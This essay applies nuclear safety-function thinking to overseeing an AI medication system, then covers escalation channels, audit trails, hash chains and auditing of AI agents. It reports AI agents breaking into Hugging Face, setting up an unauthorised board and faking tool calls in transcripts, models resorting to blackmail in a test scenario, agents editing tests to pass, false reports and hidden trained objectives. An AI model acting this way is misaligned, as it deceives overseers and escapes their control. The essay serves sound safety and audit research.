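The idea gained influence after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system and concluded that the reactor had too much coolant. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

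Emergency procedures at the time were mostly event-oriented, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose instructions. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions, and there were no instructions for an accident nobody had foreseen. Corcoran and colleagues argued that the next serious threat would differ from Three Mile Island, so redesigning plants around that one sequence would be unwise. An operator who can't identify the event can still check each safety function and restore any that is failing.

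American regulators adopted this approach. In *Task HF4*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sought procedures that let operators control a disturbance without first diagnosing its cause. More than twenty years after the accident, the NRC (2002) still asked some applicants, in a draft review plan, to put steps in an order that would work before a diagnosis. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, also advises that operators shouldn't have to rely on memorised responses in a complicated event.

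A nurse who sees a tenfold overdose can hold the dose without knowing whether the error came from a misplaced decimal point, a wrong body weight or a software fault. She can therefore skip much of the "understand" stage, which shortens the correction.

The cause still matters later. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concluded that function-oriented guidelines could be effective in theory, but raised the concern that different accidents can look alike to someone who watches only a few functions. Similarly, a high drug level in the blood could come from a wrong dose or from failing kidneys. Withholding the next dose may protect the patient for now in either case, but failing kidneys also need treatment.

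### The nuclear display

Operators can use success paths only if they know which ones are working. In older control rooms, each indicator showed a single measurement, and operators had to combine the measurements mentally (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017, *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*). The reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering patented a display that did more of the combining for them. The patent, *Critical function and success path summary display* (Scarola, Jamison and colleagues, 1995), describes a board 4.5 feet high and 6 feet wide, mounted where everyone in the control room can see it. A grid on the board shows twelve critical functions, three of which concern only the production of electricity. For each function, operators can see key measurements and the state of at least the preferred success path, including whether it is running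 and whether they can start or stop it.

When a box on the grid lights up, the operator can find out more on three levels of pages:

1. The first level is a directory of the critical functions and the success paths that belong to each.
2. The second level has a page for each function, with the operating state, availability and current performance of every path. It can also include a diagram of the paths and a graph of the key measurement over time.
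3. The third level gives diagnostic detail about the components, such as a pump's seals or motor.

In one of the patent's examples, the reactor has shut down and the emergency supply of water to the steam generators is unavailable. The operator sees that heat removal needs another path and opens the second-level page to look for one.

The display has two alarms for success paths. An unavailability alarm means that operators could not start the path and get acceptable performance from it. A performance alarm means that the path is running but achieving less than its minimum. The second alarm matters because equipment can run without having its intended effect. At Three Mile Island, the emergency feedwater pumps started as intended, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes, so a light correctly showing that the pumps were on would have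 been misleading.

The hospital could have the same problem with the route that sends doubtful orders to a pharmacist. Every message may arrive, but if replies take 25 minutes and doses are due in 20, the replies come too late. The messaging software would report no fault, so the performance alarm has to measure how long replies take. The acceptance criteria in the patent can also change with the plant's operating mode. In the hospital, a 25-minute reply might be acceptable for a routine evening dose but far too slow in the emergency department.

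Inventors don't have to show that a display improves operators' performance before they patent it, so the patent is more a source of design ideas than evidence that they work. Its alarms also depend on accurate measurements. In Scarola and colleagues' design, the software compares readings from several sensors, discards one that differs from the rest, and raises an alarm if it can't determine which are reliable. The hospital could do the equivalent by sending test orders through each path and timing them, instead of relying on each program's own status reports.

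### Success trees and shared faults

Engineers can map success paths with a success tree, which starts with a safety function and works down to the combinations of working parts that would achieve it. The tree joins branches with "or" where any one is enough, and with "and" where all are necessary. It is the counterpart of a fault tree, which works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

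A success tree and a fault tree contain the same logic in opposite forms. If holding an order needs both the software and the ward, the hold fails when either one fails, so "and" in the success tree becomes "or" in the fault tree. A fault tree helps designers find weaknesses, while a success tree is easier to use during an emergency because it shows what is left to try.

The NRC's *Browns Ferry 3 Systems Interaction Example* (1981) contains a success tree with two paths for shutting down a reactor in Alabama. The first drives in the control rods and needs 183 of 185 hydraulic units to work. The second pumps in a liquid that absorbs neutrons and needs a tank, one of two pumps and one of two explosive valves. Operators must also isolate the system that cleans the reactor's water, which needs only one of two valves.

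The example then lists links that could disable several systems together, including shared electrical power, a shared location, the same manufacturer, equal wear, and the people and procedures involved. The reactor had recently had a failure of this kind. In June 1980, 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go in fully because water had collected in shared piping that was supposed to be empty. Each rod had its own hydraulic unit, but the units had nowhere to discharge their water.

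The effect of a shared fault is easy to calculate. If three paths are independent and each is available 95% of the time, the chance that at least one is available is:

$$1-(1-0.95)^3 = 0.999875$$

That is about 99.99%. Now add a fault that disables all three paths 1% of the time:

$$0.99 \times \left[1-(1-0.95)^3\right] \approx 0.9899$$

Availability falls to about 99%. The hypothetical hospital has 3,650 harmful orders a year. If someone detected every one, the hospital would have no working path for about one of them every two years in the first case and about 37 a year in the second.

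Adding a fourth path with the same shared fault would leave the figure at about 37, while halving the shared fault would cut the figure to about 19. The hospital should therefore look for what its paths have in common before it pays for another one. Measuring each path separately also doesn't show that the remaining failures are independent, since busy nights and computer outages can affect all the paths at once.

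### A tree for the hospital

The hospital's safety function could be "no patient receives a harmful dose that the AI system ordered". Three success paths are holding the order, sending it to a pharmacist, and reverting to the previous order.

| Success path | What it needs | When it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the order | The order software accepts the hold, and the dispensing cabinet and the nurse's screen both show it | The patient needs the drug immediately |
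| Send it to a pharmacist | The message arrives, a pharmacist is free, she answers in time, and her decision reaches the ward | The dose is due before she could answer |
| Revert to the previous order | The software has saved that order, and the cabinet and the nurse's screen both receive it | There was no previous order, or it no longer suits the patient |

Within each row, everything in the second column has to work. If the message reaches the pharmacy 99.5% of the time, a pharmacist is free 97% of the time, and she answers soon enough 98.5% of the time, the chance of getting as far as her decision is about 95%, and the decision still has to get back to the ward.

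All three paths also depend on something detecting the problem. If *D* means that a check flags the harmful order, *N* means that the hospital network is working, and *H*, *P* and *R* are the hold, pharmacist and revert paths, the top of the tree is:

$$\text{success} = D \text{ and } N \text{ and } (H \text{ or } P \text{ or } R)$$

If detection has a hit rate of 80%, the network fails 1% of the time, and three otherwise independent paths each work 95% of the time, the hospital protects about 79% of the patients concerned. Almost all the remaining failures are missed detections, so a fourth path would hardly help, but a second check that catches different errors could help a great deal.

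Drawing the tree also shows that the paths are less independent than they look. Sending an order to a pharmacist protects the patient only if the order waits for her answer, so the second path usually depends on the hold in the first. If she can also phone the ward, she can still intervene when the hold fails. A recent printed list of orders on each ward would let nurses revert to an earlier dose when the network is down, though someone has to keep replacing it.

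The second safety function is to ensure that patients keep getting the treatment they need. Holding every order would prevent every harmful change but leave people without antibiotics. The best default therefore depends on the drug. Delaying a warfarin tablet for a few hours is usually a minor problem, so the software can hold a doubtful order until someone checks it. Stopping an infusion that supports a patient's blood pressure could be fatal, so the pump should normally continue at the previous rate.

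Someone also has to keep the paths ready. Corcoran and colleagues give operators three roles: keeping the plant set up to respond, running it so that dangerous events are fewer and milder, and checking that the safety functions are being achieved. An overseer who only waits for alarms does just part of the third role. To fulfill the first, the hospital could try each path during a night shift with a test order that can't reach a patient.

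### Stopping a car safely

Automated driving has a well-developed version of the same idea. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces crash risk when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 3 system can prompt a person to take over, but a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help from anyone inside.

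After a fault, a car can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or drive on to somewhere safer. Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment but is dangerous on a fast road. Pulling over needs working steering, a view of what is beside the car, and space to stop. A designer can't choose one of these as "the safe state" in advance, because the fault may rule out the preferred stop.

A normally sensible action can cause harm in the wrong situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is reasonable after many minor crashes, but here it made her injuries worse, and staying still would have been safer. Reverting a medication order carries a similar risk if the software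 doesn't check whether the patient's condition has changed since the earlier order.

### Giving agents somewhere safe to go

Software agents have no default safe fallback, like a car pulling over, so someone has to build one. An agent given an impossible task may keep trying, give up, or find a harmful workaround. If it can also report the problem to someone with the power to fix it, the work may still get done.

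OpenAI's agents lacked such an option in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Gomez (2026) notes in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that some of the tasks were impossible as configured and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting them. In its review, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident.

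The first large test of an escalation channel used a simulated blackmail scenario that Anthropic had designed. In the scenario, a model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model can threaten to reveal. Anthropic's account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), covers tests of 16 models in this and similar scenarios. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

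Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, used the blackmail scenario to test ten models with measures that companies use against insider threats, such as compliance bulletins and a channel for escalating concerns. The models took the harmful action in 38.73% of runs without any of these measures, 1.21% with an escalation channel, and 0.85% with the best-performing mitigation. None of the measures required retraining the models. However, a medication system is unlikely to encounter an opportunity for blackmail over an affair, and the harmful option in this scenario is so conspicuous that it may be easy for models to avoid.

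Gomez's later experiment is closer to ordinary work. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty automated checks, which rejected some valid solutions or contained wrong data. An agent could cheat by writing in the expected answers or editing the tests. There were 360 runs in each condition:

| What the agent received | Runs with cheating | Runs with an escalation |
|---|---|---|
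| Nothing extra | 23.6% | No channel |
| One-sentence instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | No channel |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% | No channel |
| Channel and written policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

The channel helped much less here than in the blackmail scenario, and less than the written policy did. Combining the two worked best, and with both in place six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. Agents solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, so the drop in cheating didn't come from giving up. An agent that reported a fault could carry on and submit a sound solution, which a useful safe route should allow.

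Agents may not report a problem even when they have a way to do so. In every condition, agents could have mentioned the fault in their submitted answer. They raised a concern about the checks in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of the 1,800 runs, but did so in their answers in only 11.8%. Gomez concludes that developers should check that a channel exists and also measure how often agents use it.

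The prompt told agents that escalating was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the instructions. It also didn't test over-escalation. Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault, but agents had the channel only on faulty problems. A hospital would need to know how often an agent raises false alarms about its 9,990 sound orders.

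### A tool labelled "safe"

In *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture*, Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, studied attacks that use structured data to push a model into producing malicious commands or following a harmful workflow. The group gave models an extra tool to use when they detected something unsafe, and made more than 7,000 calls to 11 models.

When models had several other tools, the safe tool cut the risk by more than 95%, but models also called it on about 20% of harmless requests. When the safe tool was the only one, it cut the risk by about 70% on average, with no false alarms in the laboratory tests. For attacks that put dangerous content into a tool call, it cut the risk by up to 70%.

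Zenity Labs also tested whether any extra tool would have the same effect. Models avoided the harmful output 80.0% of the time with only dangerous tools, 81.3% with an additional neutral tool, and 98.7% with an additional tool labelled as safe. The label seems to matter much more than having an extra tool.

The tests didn't include attackers who knew about the safe tool and tried to steer the model away from it. Prevention rates ranged from 0 to 100% across models, so a hospital would have to test the model it intends to use. If its AI system escalated 20% of sound orders, the pharmacists would receive about 2,000 unnecessary reports a day, which would take 167 hours to handle at five minutes each.

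### Somebody has to answer

Neither the coding experiment nor the safe-tool experiment shows that a person would read a report and act on it in time. In Gomez's study, the tool returned a message inviting the agent to note the problem in its solution. Such a message may change what an agent does next, but it doesn't correct a faulty medication order.

A simple queueing model shows how quickly an answering service can fail. Suppose one pharmacist can review μ = 12 orders an hour on average, and λ orders an hour arrive at random. If review times vary widely around that average, the mean time from an order's arrival to her decision is:

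$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

At six orders an hour, orders take ten minutes on average, and about 14% take longer than 20. At ten an hour, the average rises to 30 minutes, and about half take longer than 20. She still keeps up at that rate, but the path no longer protects many of the patients whose doses are due soon. The hospital needs a default for orders that get no answer, chosen for each drug as described above.

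Reports from agents also need checking. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competing agents. A hospital with several agents should confirm which agent sent each report and compare the report's claims with the patient's record. Otherwise, one faulty agent could fill the pharmacists' queue and delay other reports.

### Learning from what goes right

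The psychologist Erik Hollnagel has argued that safety work pays too much attention to failure. He uses "Safety-I" for the effort to make as few things as possible go wrong, and "Safety-II" for the effort to make as many things as possible go right. In his view, people keep complex systems working by constantly adjusting to circumstances, and the same adjustments sometimes lead to accidents. He therefore thinks investigators should study ordinary work as well as failures. In a hospital where ten of 10,000 daily orders are harmful, they would also study the 9,990 sound ones.

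This could reveal success paths that nobody designed. Perhaps the night nurses always phone the pharmacy before giving a doubled dose. Because the calls prevent harm, they never appear in an incident report, and a manager might remove the phone line to save money.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's "Safety-I" is a caricature of her field, because safety engineers have long analysed hazards before accidents happen and designed systems to prevent them. She treats safety as a control problem, in which designers identify the hazardous states a system could reach and build in constraints that keep it out of them. She also objects to relying on operators' adaptability to make up for poor design.

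In 1981, Corcoran and colleagues were already organising reactor safety around what had to succeed, which supports Leveson on the first point. Hollnagel's advice is still useful for finding habits like the nurses' phone calls. The harder disagreement is over how much people can learn from a run of good outcomes. If nurses skip a check on 1,000 orders and an average of one order in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 37% chance that none of those orders was harmful and the missing check made no difference. Watching the nurses can show that they phone the pharmacy, but the hospital still has to find out what happens when the pharmacist doesn't pick up.

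## Audit trails and independent review

If a patient bleeds after the AI system doubles her warfarin dose, the hospital needs to find out why the system doubled it and why nobody stopped the change. By then the pharmacist has approved hundreds of other orders and may not remember this one, so investigators depend on what the hospital recorded at the time.

A log is a list of events that software writes as it runs, usually for the engineers who maintain it. An audit trail is a record that must let outsiders reconstruct what happened. A hospital can log every database call and still have no audit trail if its records don't show which version of the model was running or who approved the change to that version. An audit is an examination of the evidence, often including an audit trail, to decide whether a claim about the system is true.

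*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that an audit trail should link technical events to people's decisions, such as approvals and waivers. In its hypothetical example, a health system uses an AI tool to draft doctors' notes. Months after launch, the safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results and needs to know which version of the tool was active at each visit, which prompt templates it used, and how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits. In many organisations, staff would have to piece this together from supplier documents, configuration files and emails.

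An audit also needs a claim specific enough to check, and "our AI system is safe" is too vague. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) asks that a claim name the policy and version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, a hospital might claim that in March a pharmacist approved every increased dose of a blood thinner before the pharmacy dispensed it, as version 3 of its dosing policy requires. A single increase dispensed without prior approval would disprove the claim, while supporting it requires evidence covering every increase that month. If a necessary record is missing and the auditor has found no violation, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

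### Reconstructing one order

For the warfarin order, the trail would need at least the following:

| Record | Contents | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Clotting result, weight and other drugs, with dates, as the system received them | Did the system have wrong or old information? |
| Versions | The model, prompt template, dosing rules and tool definitions in use | Which system made this change? |
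| Tool calls | Every lookup and change, with exact values and replies, including failed attempts | What did the system do, and in what order? |
| Permissions | The account used, the dose limits and the approvals in force | Did the system have authority to do it? |
| Overseer's screen | The values, alerts and layout that the pharmacist saw | What could she have known? |
| Decision | Who approved or held the order, when, and why | Why did it go through? |
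| Outcome | What the pharmacy dispensed and the nurse gave | Did the harmful dose reach the patient? |

The audit trail has to keep the inputs as the system received them, because a laboratory may later correct a result and overwrite the number the system used. It also has to record the exact values for each action. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for identifying agents lists seven minimum audit fields, which cover the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A medication trail that recorded only this minimum could show that the system changed a dose without showing the dose.

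Failed attempts are easy to leave out of an audit trail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that without the surrounding context, an auditor can't tell a clean action from a retry that got around a rule. If the AI system first tried to order 9 mg, hit a dose limit and then ordered 6 mg, the final entry alone looks like an ordinary decision.

Different organisations will probably hold different parts of this record, since the supplier knows the model version and the hospital knows the patient. The parts need a shared identifier for each order. Zhao gives a worked example of an email whose log entry has no such identifier and whose approval record was lost when the firm moved its data. Nobody can tell whether a person approved the email, and Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be as wrong as reporting compliance.

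### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator who steps through the recorded actions will see the same events every time, but running the model again on the same inputs may produce a different dose.

Language models calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them at random. If the model had a 2% chance of choosing 6 mg, an investigator would expect to see that dose about once in 50 runs. She can set the software to always pick the most probable option, but the probabilities may still differ slightly between runs because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. For example, an ordinary computer gets 0.6000000000000001 when it adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3, but 0.6 when it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Servers may group calculations differently depending on how many requests they are handling, and when two options are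 almost tied, a tiny difference can change the choice and all the text that follows.

The model may also be unavailable by the time reviewers need it. OpenAI deactivated the model mainly responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so outside investigators couldn't run it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A hospital could require its supplier to keep old versions available for a set period.

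A rerun that produces 3 mg doesn't prove that the record of 6 mg is false. Investigators learn more by running the model many times on the stored inputs, counting the errors, then changing one input and counting again. If most of the errors disappear when they replace the old clotting result with a current one, the old result probably contributed to the error.

### Hash chains

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the trail. A hash function turns any data into a short code, its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls and records what agents do, calculates the hash of entry *n* from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

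$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1},\, n,\, r_n)$$

Here is how the chain would work for the warfarin order, with shortened, invented hashes:

1. The software records "AI system changes warfarin from 3 mg to 6 mg" and calculates the hash 7c1.
2. It records "Pharmacist approves" and calculates a new hash from 7c1, the number 2 and this text. The result is e40.
3. It records "Cabinet dispenses 6 mg" and uses e40 to calculate the third hash, 95b.
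4. Someone later changes "6 mg" to "4 mg" in the first entry. An auditor recalculates its hash and gets b28, which doesn't match the stored 7c1.
5. If the culprit also replaces 7c1 with b28, the second entry no longer matches, because its hash depends on 7c1. To hide the edit, the culprit has to recalculate every later hash.

An administrator who controls the whole database can rewrite entries and recalculate the hashes to match. To make such changes detectable, the hospital can regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the hospital. If it does this every midnight, rewriting Monday's entries on Tuesday will cause a mismatch, although an administrator could still rewrite them undetected on Monday evening. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that if an operator keeps a log entirely on its own systems, auditors still have to trust the operator.

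A hash chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them. It can't reveal an event the software never recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system built on such chains, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding agent's harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls and records them. The altered harness left one of the model's replies out of the record in 14 runs and added a made-up sentence in another 14. The record's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

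Omissions also happen without tampering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. A harness's log is still better evidence than the agent's own summary, but it isn't an independent account. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record.

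### A second record

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against independent evidence. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people whether someone had altered them. They also kept a ledger outside the harness that captured what passed between the harness and the model, and used software to compare the records with the ledger. The last row of the table comes from a different set of runs, for which they had fixed the comparison rules in advance.

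| Method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it flagged records more readily, whether or not they had been altered. It was worse than Claude at telling altered records from unaltered ones (*d′* of about 1.2, compared with 1.6). The researchers designed the alterations to be hard to spot, so crude tampering would probably be easier to find.

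Zhao proves that a second record is necessary by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, the agent took only the actions in its log, and in the other it also took a forbidden action and left it out. The log is identical in both, so no method that relies on the log alone can tell them apart, however many signatures protect it.

The hospital's dispensing cabinet already records what it releases, and a bedside scanner can record what the nurse gives. Auditors should compare these records with the AI system's trail and look for entries missing from either. If the cabinet released 6 mg and the trail contains no such order, the trail may have a gap. If the trail contains an order that the cabinet never filled, the patient may have missed a dose, or the entry may be false. The comparison only works if different people control the records, and it won't reveal an error that affects both,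 such as a wrong laboratory result.

The AI system also needs its own account. In Zhao's example, a signed log lists three emails while the mail server shows four. Auditors can't tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth.

### Auditing the overseer's decision

A logged approval shows that someone using a particular account clicked a button, but not that they read or understood the order. How long the order was open gives a hint. A pharmacist who approves it after two seconds probably didn't check the clotting result, but one who takes twenty seconds may not have checked it either.

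The hospital could learn more by showing the same screen to other pharmacists without telling them the first decision or what happened to the patient. If eight out of ten also approve the order, the screen probably contributed more to the error than the first pharmacist did. These reviews should mix harmful orders with sound ones. People who know that a patient came to harm tend to overestimate how obvious the warning signs were, which is called hindsight bias.

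Decisions not to act need auditing too. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An auditor would want to know what the alert showed, whether those staff had the authority to stop the evaluation, and what they thought they would lose by stopping it. Without a record of their reasons, the decision may look worse in hindsight than it was, and the company can't tell whether to improve the alert, the training or the rules for stopping.

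Managers might also use the trail to rank pharmacists by speed, which would reward approving orders without reading them. The hospital should decide who may see individual decisions before it starts recording them.

### Privacy and retention

Most of the details that make an audit trail useful to investigators are private, such as patients' diagnoses and test results. Privacy rules often limit how long an organisation may keep such information, but deleting an entry from a hash-chained trail would break the chain.

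*aiAuthZ* avoids the problem by calculating the chain from each decision and a hash of the private details, and storing the encrypted details separately. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted details and adds an entry recording this, and the chain still passes verification. Someone could guess a short private value, such as a dose, by hashing every plausible dose until one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

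After erasure, the hospital can still prove that a pharmacist approved a particular order but can no longer reconstruct what she saw. It therefore has to keep the full details long enough to detect errors that emerge slowly. Harm from a faulty kidney rule, for example, might take months to distinguish from ordinary illness. The hospital could also suspend erasure for any order connected to a reported injury.

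Records shared with outside auditors can also leak from the auditors' systems. METR (2026) disclosed security failings of its own that in principle gave attackers access to some sensitive model output, though it believes they did not obtain it. A hospital can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its own computers, so that they don't need to take copies away.

### Reading very large sets of transcripts

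After the Hugging Face attack, investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so if the transcripts averaged just one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

Several tools help people work through material on this scale. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing models, has a viewer that displays each run message by message, with tool calls and scores. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary language and uses a model to search the transcripts for it. Docent then groups similar matches and links them to the relevant passages. In Anthropic's Petri, one model generates transcripts by holding test conversations with the model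 under examination, and another scores them so that people can read the most worrying first.

A hospital auditor might search for orders in which the AI system relied on an outdated kidney result, group the matches by ward and drug, read a summary of each group, and then open a few original records. Each stage can lose evidence. The search may miss cases, so she should also read a random sample of the orders it did not return. Grouping may merge two different causes. METR's investigators combined attempts to trick an automated scorer and attempts to tamper with logs into one category because their classifier was poor at telling them apart.

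AI models can help audit an agent's work, but their accounts of the evidence are unreliable. In Dai and colleagues' study, three models identified the fault that an agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record of the agent's work, and in at most 17% when they had only the final code. However, 4% to 15% of the passages they cited did not exist in the material. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words. Auditing software should therefore check that each quoted passage exists and show who or what wrote it.

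### Testing the auditors

Researchers can test auditors by planting a problem in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scorer used in its training, even when this made its answers worse. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim. The three with access to its internal parameters and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that the access auditors have affects what they can find.

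Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

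| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| With changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| With many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

More evidence didn't always help the investigator, which sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful results from noise, or saw a clue without working out what it meant. Petri's summaries increased the number of runs in which it found excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but reduced the number in which it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's standard scenarios, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage, so a hospital would need to write its own.

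Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, the investigator identified more than 80% of the behaviours when models had learned them from documents describing the behaviours. It did much worse when models had learned from example conversations. A test on one kind of artificial fault may therefore be a poor guide to how well an investigator would find real faults.

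Every model in the benchmark had a fault, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model. Some of the faults may also have been too faint to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly displayed their stated behaviour. However, it compared these models with Qwen3-14B, while Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from models based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

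The hospital mostly needs auditors who can find honest mistakes rather than secret aims. It can test them more directly by planting known errors in copies of old records, removing some of the evidence, and checking whether the auditors find the errors and recognise when they can't reach a verdict. Zhao proposes a similar test, which nobody has yet run.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

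Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack as outside auditors working to a deadline. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but not retrieve it themselves. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Most were fragments of files. The investigators reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files, then used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to sort them, trace who wrote and read them, and pick out passages for people to check.

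The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents that took part. After METR raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any use of the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it because many had gaps.

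The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked. Agents had also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts contained fake tool calls, but all the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign that an agent had edited or deleted a transcript afterwards, though they couldn't rule it out.

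The AI analysts were a weak point. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third did not make clear that an agent's plainly malicious action was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself about 5% of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Using another company's model for part of the work might have reduced this risk, but people would still have had to check the results.

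METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they collaborated. The questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. The outside report therefore doesn't judge the on-call staff's decision on 27 June. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the incident and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

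### Who investigates, and who learns the result

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for bringing aviation's methods to AI. In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020), he puts audit trails first among 15 recommendations, which also include independent oversight and the reporting of near misses. He and Gregory Falco later led an international team that proposed independent audits of AI systems. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* describes the proposal as a combination of advance risk assessments, audit trails modelled on flight recorders, and enforcement. Companies would conduct annual audits, as they do with their accounts. Courts and government agencies could make audits compulsory, and insurers could charge less for systems with good safety records.

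The flight recorder is a useful model because the crew can't rewrite it and it takes many of its readings directly from the aircraft. An agent's harness is less independent, because it is part of the system being audited and produces the only record of what happened. The flight recorder is a weaker model for deciding when to investigate. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a patient who bleeds on too much warfarin may look like any other sick patient. Many of the 3,650 harmful orders a year would never prompt anyone to check the record. Financial auditing fits this problem better, because auditors check samples of ordinary transactions whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

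METR's investigation had less independence than either model provides:

| | Air accident investigation by the NTSB | Audit of a listed company | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The NTSB, under its legal mandate | The company, because the law requires it | OpenAI and METR, by agreement |
| Access | The NTSB can compel evidence | The company must supply records, and the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts | OpenAI supplied the data and staff |
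| Who controls publication | The NTSB | The auditor writes a public opinion, but most of its working papers stay private | METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |

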